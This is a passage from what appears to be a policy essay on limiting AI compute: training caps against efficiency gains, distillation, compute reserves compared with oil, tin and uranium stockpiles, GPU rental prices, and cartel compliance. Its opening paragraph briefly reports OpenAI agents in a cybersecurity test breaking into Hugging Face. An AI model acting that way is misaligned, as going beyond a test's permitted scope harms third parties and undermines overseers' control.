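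McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 operations had already failed to cover a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. Sacks objects that this would burden small developers and help the richest laboratories. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

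Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, however, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov says Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more compute. He guesses that the first Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and thinks methods developed since then might produce an equally good model with 10^26. If he is right, a threshold between those two figures would have caught the original but would miss an equally good model made a few months later.

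In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms (Kaplan, 2026). He bases this on the company's own training records, which few outsiders can check.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside estimate. Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so it is hard to compare models from different years. The paper uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

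They then assumed a simple relationship between capability and training:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much a developer gains from extra compute while its methods stay the same, and b is how good the methods are. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

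The sixfold figure is unreliable because it depends on an unreliable estimate of k. Using only the second Llama generation gives a fourfold gain, while using only the third gives a twentyfold gain, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Including statistical error widens the range to between no gain and a fiftyfold gain.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost fell much faster on one test of PhD-level science, where a score of 75% went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures show how soon an expensive ability can become affordable to almost anyone. But they can't be used to measure how quickly a limit on training becomes less effective, because they are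 the costs of using finished models and also fall when chips get cheaper.

### A cap of 10^26 after three years

Suppose governments ban all training runs above 10^26 operations and efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year. The second column of this table shows how many operations the best permitted model would have needed with the methods in use when the ban began. The third shows the cap needed to keep capability at its original level.

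| Years | A fixed cap allows what once took | A cap that holds capability still | H100s that reach the falling cap in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 230 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 40 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, then after two years a fixed cap would allow a model that once required 36 times the limit. The multiple would be 16 if the compute needed fell fourfold each year, and 400 if it fell twentyfold.

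Lowering the cap sixfold every year would solve this in theory, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. After about three and a half years, 16 H100s running for a year could reach the cap. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets clusters of that size go unmonitored. backslashN notes a similar weakness in Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them.

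The table may exaggerate how quickly small clusters become dangerous, because some algorithmic improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A hidden cluster of 40 chips would gain little from such a design. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

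Limits on the supply of chips erode too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observes that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. The world's compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, its useful power grows about twentyfold a year. If governments stopped all growth in the number and power of chips, and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, useful power would still grow sixfold a year, doubling about every four and a half months instead of about every three.

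### Longer thinking and borrowed answers

Limits on training leave developers free to use more compute when they run a model. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses. A model that uses 400 billion parameters per token therefore performs about 8 × 10^18 operations to write 10 million tokens of reasoning, which takes about six GPU-hours at the rate used earlier. An ordinary 1,000-token answer takes a ten-thousandth of that compute. Developers can have a model reason for longer, or run thousands of copies on different parts of a problem, without further training.

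Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index. Since reasoning models arrived, the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Part of the gain comes from running models for longer and part from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning would count towards a cap on total training operations if the rules were written to include it.

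Some alternatives to counting operations would not capture reinforcement learning at all. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Kaplan's reply, which uses OpenAI's own models as examples. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the stronger o3. Kaplan also worries that developers would respond with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

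A developer can also train a model with much less compute by using another model's answers as training data, a method called distillation. Suppose it trains a free 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run would take about 1.8 × 10^21 operations, which one server with eight H100s could do in a week. That is less than a fifty-thousandth of a 10^26 cap, and it is below even the 10^22 operations at which Scher and colleagues' draft begins to require approval.

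A distilled model benefits from the compute that went into its teacher, but the usual accounting leaves that compute out, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate. Distillation weakens a cap meant to keep followers behind more than it weakens one meant to restrain the leaders, who have no stronger model to copy.

Limits on chips address more of the danger from AI than limits on training do, because running a model also requires chips. A small group could still get enough chips to run one model, but not enough to run a hundred thousand agents at once.

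### Why efficiency itself needs compute

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by trying out ideas, most of which fail, and the trials need chips. A limit on compute might therefore slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise make the limit ineffective.

Anthropic's compute spending fits this view. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $4 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $280 million, or roughly 3% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for experiments, other training and serving customers, so regulators who look only at the largest run would see very little of the total.

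The evaluation group METR tried to find out how far AI itself had sped up research at Anthropic. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks this gives compute too little credit. A company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more chips to test their ideas, and once he counts those chips, AI's share falls below half. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

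software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a government halved research compute and the same people kept working, progress would slow to 73% of its former speed (0.5^0.45). A cut of three quarters, roughly what Larsen and Dean would require of the company in their example, would slow it to 54%. The effect would be larger if AI did most of the research, because AI systems also run on chips. Halving both the compute for experiments and the number of AI systems doing research would halve the speed of progress.

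These numbers depend on exponents that nobody has measured well, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives less reason to expect such limits to work. Even under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute would reduce the yearly gain from sixfold to about 3.7-fold, and a fixed cap would still lose most of its effect within two years.

Better algorithms are another reason to watch the developers with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that these algorithms let more people train a model of a given standard each year, while the largest developers use them to reach abilities that no model had before. A limit on very large clusters may therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, even if it cannot stop others from acquiring it later. The delay is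 useful if governments and companies use it to prepare defences.

### The Chinese lag as a test

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese models lag by only about six months. Kapoor and Narayanan also give a lag of months for freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese. Chinese models should be well behind if compute matters as much as supporters of controls believe.

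Of the computing power added since 2022, the United States has about seven times as much as China. By a rough calculation, a Chinese developer with a seventh of its American rival's compute and equally good methods would reach the rival's present level in about eight months if the useful power of its compute grew twentyfold a year. If its training runs stayed the same size and only efficiency improved, it would need about 13 months.

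The actual lag seems to be somewhat shorter than either figure. Compute may matter less than the calculation assumes, but Chinese developers can also distil American models, rent chips abroad and use smuggled ones, any of which would shorten the lag even if chips are important. The controls may not account for the whole lag either, since American companies were ahead before 2022 and had more money. Chinese companies also bought many chips before the rules tightened and kept using them for years.

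Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because the leading companies don't release some of their best systems. The lowest loss that Anthropic published in December 2026 belonged to a system it used only internally. Measuring the lag in months can also hide a widening gap. When the best score on Epoch AI's index was rising by 6 points a year, a country six months behind trailed by 3 points, but at 14 points a year the same lag is 7 points.

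So the lag is weak evidence either way. It does count against two extreme claims: that chip controls would leave China years behind, and that Chinese engineers would be ahead by now because scarcity forced them to be efficient.

### Data that would settle the question

The sixfold estimate is uncertain largely because it relies on three generations of models from one company. If several developers trained models of different sizes with both old and new methods, and published the operations used and the test scores, researchers could measure k properly and see whether the gains hold in small runs. Davidson asks AI companies to publish such data, which would show whether a cap needs to fall sixfold a year or much more slowly.

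Finding out whether limits on compute slow research requires records of how companies use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, and gives a first snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Larsen and Dean want each company to log the GPU-hours of every task. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

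Secrecy is the main obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

A trial would be more convincing than records. A company could halve one group of researchers' compute for six months, leave a similar group's unchanged, and compare how much each improved training efficiency. Greenblatt's formula predicts that the first group would work about 27% more slowly. Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay its next large training run by six weeks, but this was not an equivalent test because its researchers could use the freed chips for other experiments.

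## Can compute be held in reserve?

Governments might build a reserve of compute to supply hospitals, security teams and the armed forces in an emergency, as OpenAI's letter to Congress proposed. Or they might build one to keep chips off the market so that AI advances more slowly, which is the purpose of the reserve that Sastry and colleagues described. Better algorithms help an emergency reserve, because the same chips can do more work each year, but they weaken a reserve meant to slow AI. The two reserves also require opposite strengths from their managers, who have to release compute quickly in an emergency but keep refusing people who want it if the aim is to slow AI.

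### How the oil reserves work

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores oil in 60 caverns that engineers dissolved out of underground salt at four sites in Texas and Louisiana. To release oil, operators pump water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil out through a well and into commercial pipelines. *Energy Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the reserve can release oil about six times faster than it can take it in. Its staff must be ready to start releasing oil within 13 days.

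The President decides when an emergency justifies a release and how much oil to sell. Congress can also order sales to raise money, and the Energy Secretary can lend oil to companies, which later return it with some extra.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) requires members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of the previous year's net imports, and oil that private companies hold counts towards this requirement. The United States now exports more oil than it imports, so the rule no longer requires it to hold any. The United States still supplies just over 40% of any joint release.

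The 90-day rule does not carry over easily to chips. A country that loses its oil imports starts running out at once, because it burns what it has. If a war stopped all deliveries of chips from Taiwan, existing data centres would go on working for years, but the country would lose further growth in compute. A rule could still require a reserve equal to 90 days of purchases. At the 2025 rate, the American share would be about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $70 billion at $30,000 each and provide three more months of growth.

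### What releases do to oil prices

Oil prices often fall after a reserve release, but some of those falls would have happened anyway. In 1991, for example, the United States sold oil from its reserve while allied forces were winning the Gulf War and other producers were pumping more. Kilian and Zhou (2020) tried to separate these causes in *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* They built a statistical model of the world oil market from monthly data for 1977–2018 on production, economic activity, stocks, prices and changes in the US reserve, then estimated what the price would have been without each intervention.

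Releases from government oil stocks have mostly had small effects on the price. The releases after Iraq invaded Kuwait lowered it by $2 a barrel after seven months, and the one after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lowered it by $3 after three months. But the release during the Libyan crisis of 2011 lowered it by as much as $12 after four months. Private companies tend to add to their own stocks when the government sells, which cancels part of the effect at first.

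Kilian and Zhou also estimate that taking oil off the market to expand the reserve between 2001 and 2005 raised the price by only $4 a barrel. But the reserve was always small compared with the market. The 650 million barrels it held in 2018 equalled seven days of world production, so its history is weak evidence of what would happen if a government withheld half of all new chips.

### The release of 2026

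The war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much harder test. It disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the size of any earlier joint release, and the United States promised 172 million of them.

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie calculated that the American oil would reach the market at about 1.4 million barrels a day, and that all members together would supply about 3.3 million. The combined total was well short of the lost exports. The IEA (2026) itself said that reopening the strait mattered more than the stocks.

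Prices later supported that view. According to the Chicago Fed's *The Aftermath of the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026), oil mostly cost between $90 and $110 a barrel until mid-June, when the United States and Iran reached an understanding that partly reopened the strait. By late June the price was close to its pre-war level. The released oil may well have prevented a higher peak, but economists have not yet separated its effect from those of other events that spring.

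The relief did not last. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that by October diesel had reached record prices in many markets, and IEA members agreed to speed up the rest of the release. They had released about 330 million barrels by the middle of that month, according to *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026). The US reserve held 413 million barrels at the end of 2025. By 27 November it was down to 270 million (Jeles, 2026, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*), its lowest level since 1982. Occhino expects it to hold about 243 million once the last deliveries leave. The Energy Secretary has warned that draining the storage caverns too far could damage them.

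The oil reserve can deliver in an emergency, even if it cannot replace a long-lasting loss of supply. It is a worse model for holding goods back. Nearly 70% of the oil released between 1985 and 2025 left the reserve after 2013, partly because Congress sold oil to pay for other things. GAO found that Congress has set no current target for how much the reserve should hold.

Politicians also like to release oil when fuel is expensive. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) describes the March decision as agreement to President Trump's "request to lower energy prices". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had warned against running the reserve as a "Federal Reserve of Oil", partly because of this temptation. The managers of a compute reserve would feel similar pressure when chips are scarce and expensive, and if they gave in, the reserve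 would no longer slow anything.

### How the tin buffer stock ran out of money

The International Tin Council, which governments of tin-producing and tin-using countries set up in 1956, tried to keep the price of tin within a band. The Council's manager could buy tin when the price was in the lowest third of the band, and had to buy at the floor. He could sell when the price was in the top third, and had to sell at the ceiling. The Council could also limit its producing members' exports.

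*The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) explains why a buffer stock copes much better with a rising price than with a falling one. If the price keeps rising, the manager eventually sells all the tin, usually at a profit. If it keeps falling, he spends all the cash and is left with tin worth less than he paid for it.

Tin prices rose for most of the Council's early years. High prices encouraged manufacturers to use less tin, kept expensive mines open and rewarded producers outside the agreement, above all Brazil, which raised its output from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988. Between 1978 and 1983 the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more than it used, even though the Council was restricting exports. The surplus averaged about 18,000 tonnes a year, only about a tenth of yearly consumption.

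The manager ran short of cash, so he borrowed against the tin he already held and bought more, which he could then borrow against as well. Banks lent up to 75% of the tin's value. Starting with £100 million of tin, a borrower could in principle build up £400 million of it, with £300 million of debt:

100 + 75 + 56 + 42 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.75) = 400

At that point a 25% fall in the price wipes out the borrower's own £100 million.

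By 24 October 1985 the money had run out, and the Council admitted that it could no longer meet its debts. Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990) puts the amount it owed banks and metal brokers at about £900 million, while Rogers puts it at over £300 million. The 22 member states refused to pay, and the courts agreed that they did not have to. *Tin Price in 1986* puts that year's average price 47% below 1985's. Mines closed around the world, and tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production.

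A compute reserve could avoid the Council's worst mistake, because it would not have to promise chipmakers a minimum price. But it would face a far faster increase in supply. Withholding half of the new chips of 2025 would have cost about $200 billion. Since then, the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the price per unit of computing power has normally fallen by about a quarter a year. The reserve's annual cost would therefore nearly double every year and pass $600 billion in 2027. Renting out the chips would recover much of this cost, but it would also put them back on the market.

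The United States withheld a large amount of tin for decades. By 1955 its strategic stockpile had reached 350,000 tonnes, about two years of world consumption and far more than it needed for defence. It began selling the surplus in 1962, slowly, because producing countries did not want it to disrupt the market, and had sold about 184,000 tonnes by the end of 1989. Rogers cites research finding that this stockpile did more than the International Tin Council's to steady the market between 1960 and 1975. A rich government can evidently hold back a large share of a metal and release it gradually. But the tin was as good in 1989 as it had been in the 1950s, and no chip keeps its value for nearly that long.

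### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Some governments with nuclear power stations want their own enrichment plants because they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. Those plants could also make material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up an emergency stock of reactor uranium to give governments less reason to build them. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for the stock in 2006 on condition that governments added $100 million. The storage site opened in Kazakhstan in 2017, and by the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor.

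A country can buy from this fuel bank if its normal supply has failed, it cannot find another supplier and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about its nuclear material. The buyer pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency refill the stock. It may not enrich the uranium further, or pass it on without permission. It does not have to give up its right to enrich other uranium, however, because many developing countries refused to do so. No country is known to have bought from the bank, so it is hard to say whether the offer has changed any government's plans.

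A fuel bank for compute might sell GPU-hours to countries that let inspectors into their own data centres. It could enforce its terms more easily than the uranium bank can, since the operator could end a customer's access within minutes. For the same reason, renting time on foreign machines would not much reassure a government that already feared losing access to foreign chips. It might trust the bank more if several countries jointly owned the machines and had agreed in advance on the few reasons for cutting off a customer.

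### Governments as the only buyer

The closest precedent for a compute reserve is the US Atomic Energy Commission's control of nuclear fuel. A 1946 law gave the Commission ownership of all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and it was the only legal buyer of American uranium ore. When private companies began to build reactors in the 1950s, the Commission leased them the fuel. Companies could not own it until Congress changed the law in 1964.

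The Commission could decide who used enriched uranium, but it did not make uranium scarce. It wanted more for weapons, so it offered miners guaranteed prices and paid bonuses for new discoveries. American output rose from under 200 tons of uranium oxide in 1949 to more than 17,000 tons in 1960. By then the Commission had contracted for more than it needed, and it spent the next decade cutting back and postponing its purchases. A compute reserve would encourage chipmakers to expand in the same way. That would help if its managers later wanted to release more chips, but if they wanted to hold chips back indefinitely, their purchases would fund growth in the supply they were trying to limit.

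European governments gave a similar role to the Euratom Supply Agency, which began work in 1960. Legally, it has the exclusive right to contract for nuclear fuel in the European Union, and the Euratom community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium there. In practice, power companies find their own suppliers and agree on a price, and the agency then signs the contract. It intervenes mainly to stop Europe from depending too much on one source. In the 1990s it prevented a German power company from buying cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, and the European courts upheld its decision.

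Under an arrangement like Euratom's, a public agency could leave chip sales to the market but require its signature on every large order, refusing or delaying those from developers that had not passed a safety review. This would cost much less than buying the chips, because the agency would not have to store them or bear their loss in value. But it would also have no chips to release in an emergency. Unusual orders would be harder to interpret than they are for uranium, because a power company's fuel needs are easy to predict, whereas an AI company may suddenly double its order just because it has found more customers.

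### How fast chips lose value

Suppose a government buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, for $3 billion in total, and stores them. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar usually improves by around 30–40% a year. After two years, the same computing power would cost about $1.8 billion at the 30% rate, or $1.5 billion at 40%. The reserve would therefore lose an average of $600–750 million in value a year over those two years, even though the chips still work as well as when the government bought them.

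Storing chips costs even more in lost rental income. In October 2025, when rents were low, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour. Rented around the clock at that price, it would bring in about $14,900 a year, half its purchase price, before electricity and other expenses. For 100,000 chips, that is nearly $1.5 billion a year.

Chips in use wear out or fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That is about nine faults a year for every 100 chips, though many of the affected chips could be used again after a restart or repair. Most chips therefore last for several years, and cloud companies commonly spread their cost over six years in their accounts. Until late 2025, many financial analysts thought this was too optimistic because they expected new chips to make old ones nearly worthless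 well before then.

### The rising rent of an old chip

Then old chips became more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The table shows prices for one-year contracts, including the range covering the middle half.

| Period | Dollars per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
| January–March 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 |
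| October–December 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

Between early 2023 and October 2025 the rent fell by 44%, about as the analysts expected, but it then rose by 38% in five months. CNAS reported that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. In this series, the April 2026 price was the highest since early 2024 but still about a fifth below that of early 2023.

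SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, openly available models, and image and video generation. Memory prices also jumped, and server makers raised their prices even more, so some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres. AI developers renewed the contracts on their old chips instead of returning them to the market. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that helps customers find chips and sells price data, so it gains from interest in this market, but its account agrees with CNAS's findings about factories.

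During the shortage, rental prices rose for chips released since 2020 but fell for older ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares prices that cloud companies posted in October 2024 and November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of chips and providers changed over the two years, but they suggest that a shortage can keep chips valuable for a few extra years, though not indefinitely.

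This somewhat strengthens the case for an emergency reserve, because its chips would hold their value best when everyone else was short of them. But it doesn't justify storing the chips, since a government that had rented out its H100s would have had the same valuable chips in 2026, plus several years of income.

### Stored chips or a call on working ones

Nadaner and Gray called for a strategic reserve of semiconductors in *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, after the pandemic's chip shortages. They admitted that other federal stockpiles had met with "decidedly mixed success". The one for protective medical equipment, for example, was nearly empty when Covid-19 arrived. A stockpile makes sense for ordinary chips of the kind carmakers need, since a factory can fit a stored chip into a car the same day.

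AI chips stored in a warehouse would be put to use too late for most emergencies. Operators usually need three to six months to install new chips, even when a building with enough power and cooling is ready. By comparison, the oil reserve has to start deliveries within 13 days.

The alternative is a right to call on chips that are already running, as in the 2021 blueprint. A government could, for example, pay cloud companies a tenth of the normal rent for the right to take over 100,000 H100s at a day's notice. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the full rent is about $2.1 billion a year, so the right would cost about $210 million a year. Using the chips for a month would add about $170 million. The one-tenth fee is a guess, but even at three times that price, the right would cost no more per year than stored chips lose in value, and the government would not need $3 billion up front.

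The government would have to sign the contracts before a shortage begins. By February 2026 short-term H100 rentals had sold out. SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none. A government with money but no contract would have had to wait with the other buyers. The contracts would also need to specify whose work stops first, because delaying a company's video generation or the training of a new model is safer than cutting off a hospital's software.

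Such a right does not cover every case. The emergency itself might disable the data centres. Intelligence agencies cannot move secret work onto a public cloud, so they would still need their own machines.

A right to call on chips could also slow AI, although its supporters propose it for emergencies. If a government took 30% of a developer's research chips for defensive work, Greenblatt's formula implies that the developer's algorithms would improve about 15% more slowly while this lasted. Unlike a reserve of new chips, this right would apply to chips that developers already have, and the government could return them without releasing a large stock at once. But developers would resist signing such a contract if they expected the government to use it to slow AI.

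### Trying it with real machines

A drill would show whether a compute reserve works in an emergency. So far, officials have only talked through an imagined crisis. They could instead ask several cloud companies for 10,000 chips without warning, then record how many hours pass before the chips do useful work and which customers lose service. If this took days, the right to requisition chips already in use would be far better than storing spare chips in a warehouse, but if it took months, the government would need to own more machines. The government could also use an auction to set the fee it pays for this right instead of guessing, since cloud companies would have to state the lowest price at which they would accept interruptions.

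Holding chips back is harder to test, because no government has withheld a large share of a good that improves this quickly. Rental prices will provide some evidence when new factories relieve the shortage. If the price of renting an H100 drops well below its 2025 low, a reserve that had bought chips at 2026 prices would face losses like the Tin Council's. A government could also run a small trial by delaying a tenth of the sales of one new chip for six months. If developers bought more of other chips and their research did not slow, a reserve would have to control nearly the whole market to slow research.

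## Do producers keep to agreements to limit supply?

A government that wants fewer AI chips in use could ask chipmakers, or the countries where the chips are made, to agree to limit supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed such an agreement, the "Chip Producers Alliance", which would cost taxpayers far less than a reserve that buys up half the world's new chips. But these agreements have a poor reputation. When producers of oil, uranium and memory chips tried to hold back supply, either members cheated or suppliers outside the agreement made up the difference.

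### Why cartel members cheat

Suppose two companies make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units they sell between them. Their combined profit is highest if they sell 45 units in total. If they each sell half of that, the price is $55 and each company makes a profit of $1,012.50.

Each company could then earn more by breaking the agreement. If one raises its output to 33.75 units while the other keeps to the agreement, the price drops to $43.75. The company that broke the agreement earns about $1,139 and the other only about $759. If both abandon the agreement and compete, they sell 30 units each at $40 and earn $900 each, less than if both had kept to it.

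Companies that deal with each other year after year have a reason to keep an agreement to limit supply. In this example, a company that cheats gains about $127 in the first year, but if its partner then competes permanently, it loses $112.50 in every later year. A company will therefore keep the agreement if a dollar next year is worth more than 53 cents to it today. If the partner takes two years to notice the cheating, the threshold rises to 73 cents, which is why cartel members put so much effort into checking one another's sales.

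Cheating is more tempting when an agreement has more members. If five companies share the same 45 units, each earns $405, but one that cheats can earn $729, which is 80% more. With two companies, the cheater gained only 12.5%.

### Texas puts its quotas into law

In October 1930 drillers found a huge oilfield in East Texas. Everyone with a well could draw oil from under the neighbours' land, so they all pumped as fast as they could. By the middle of 1931 the field was producing about a million barrels a day, and crude had fallen from around $1 a barrel to as little as 10 cents. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil, ordered producers to cut back. Many ignored the order, and a federal court ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers. In August the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells.

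Producers began to keep to their quotas once legislators had closed gaps in the law. In 1932 Texas gave the commission the power to match output to demand. Producers went on sending "hot oil", pumped above their quotas, to buyers in other states until Congress banned that trade in 1935. After that, producers could still exceed their quotas but had trouble shipping the extra oil. The system lasted until 1972, when demand had grown so much that the commission let the wells run at full capacity.

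Texas's limits on oil production also needed protection from imports. By the 1950s cheap foreign oil was replacing some of what Texans left in the ground, and from 1959 the United States limited imports. A chip quota in one country would need similar protection or, more likely, the agreement of every other country that makes advanced chips.

### OPEC's quotas since 1982

OPEC's founders modelled it on the Texas commission, but OPEC has no courts or police to enforce its decisions. It began assigning formal quotas in 1982. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a change.

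In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan compared OPEC's quotas with what members pumped between 1982 and 2009. As a group, the main members exceeded their quotas in 96% of months. On average, they produced 10% more than their quotas allowed. The excess was 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya's output in 2009.

Colgan found that changes in OPEC's quotas could explain at most 1.8% of the month-to-month changes in output. Even if OPEC had expected some cheating and set its quotas low to allow for it, output should still have moved when the quotas did. Countries that joined OPEC went on raising production about as fast as before. Members did pump their reserves more slowly than other countries, but most of the difference disappeared once Colgan accounted for factors such as investment risk and how much oil a country has per person. Excluding Saudi Arabia, the remaining difference was about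 2% of the world market, and it may have been due to chance.

Some economists think OPEC has held back much more. *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, by Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, estimates that the world would have saved about $744 billion between 1970 and 2014 if the cheapest oil had always been extracted first. It attributes 14–22% of that, or roughly $105–163 billion, to market power. NBER's *Limits on OPEC Output Increase Global Oil Production Costs* (2017), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, explains that OPEC has the cheapest oil, so when its members hold back, producers with higher costs sell more.

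These results conflict less than they seem to. Saudi Arabia is big enough to profit from holding back oil even if others do not. Colgan accepts that it probably has some market power, but argues that OPEC's agreements add little to that power. The statistics cannot fully settle this, because many of the countries with the most oil per person belong to OPEC, and the effect of membership is hard to separate from the effect of having so much oil. Still, the case that one large producer can limit supply is much stronger than the case that a dozen can do it by agreement.

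If OPEC did restrict output, the climate benefited, though no member meant to protect it. Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues estimate in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* that OPEC's market power prevented more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, nearly two years' worth at today's rate. Chipmakers that charge high prices may likewise already be slowing AI a little without meaning to.

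### OPEC loses a member

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC on 1 May 2026, after 59 years. It also left OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia. Tension with other members had been growing for years, according to *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026). US government data suggest that the departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31% (Times of Oman, *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026).

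In September, after leaving OPEC, the UAE pumped 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its old quota would have allowed. It is hard to tell whether the quota had been holding it back, because the Iran war had disrupted the whole region and most of the Gulf members that stayed were producing less than their quotas. One analyst quoted in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) says that leaving "clearly helped", while another mainly credits the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports early. The state oil company disputes the figures.

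The remaining members disagree about how to measure what each can produce. OPEC+ bases its quotas on these figures, so a country that claims a higher capacity gets a larger quota. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that on 29 November the group failed to agree on new figures because Iraq held up the assessment. *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, by the oil analyst Johnston (2026), reports renewed threats that Iraq might quit if it did not get an unreasonably high estimate. It is also unclear whether the group extended the old quotas. *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* (Waters) says it extended them for three months, but Johnston says it did not do so explicitly.

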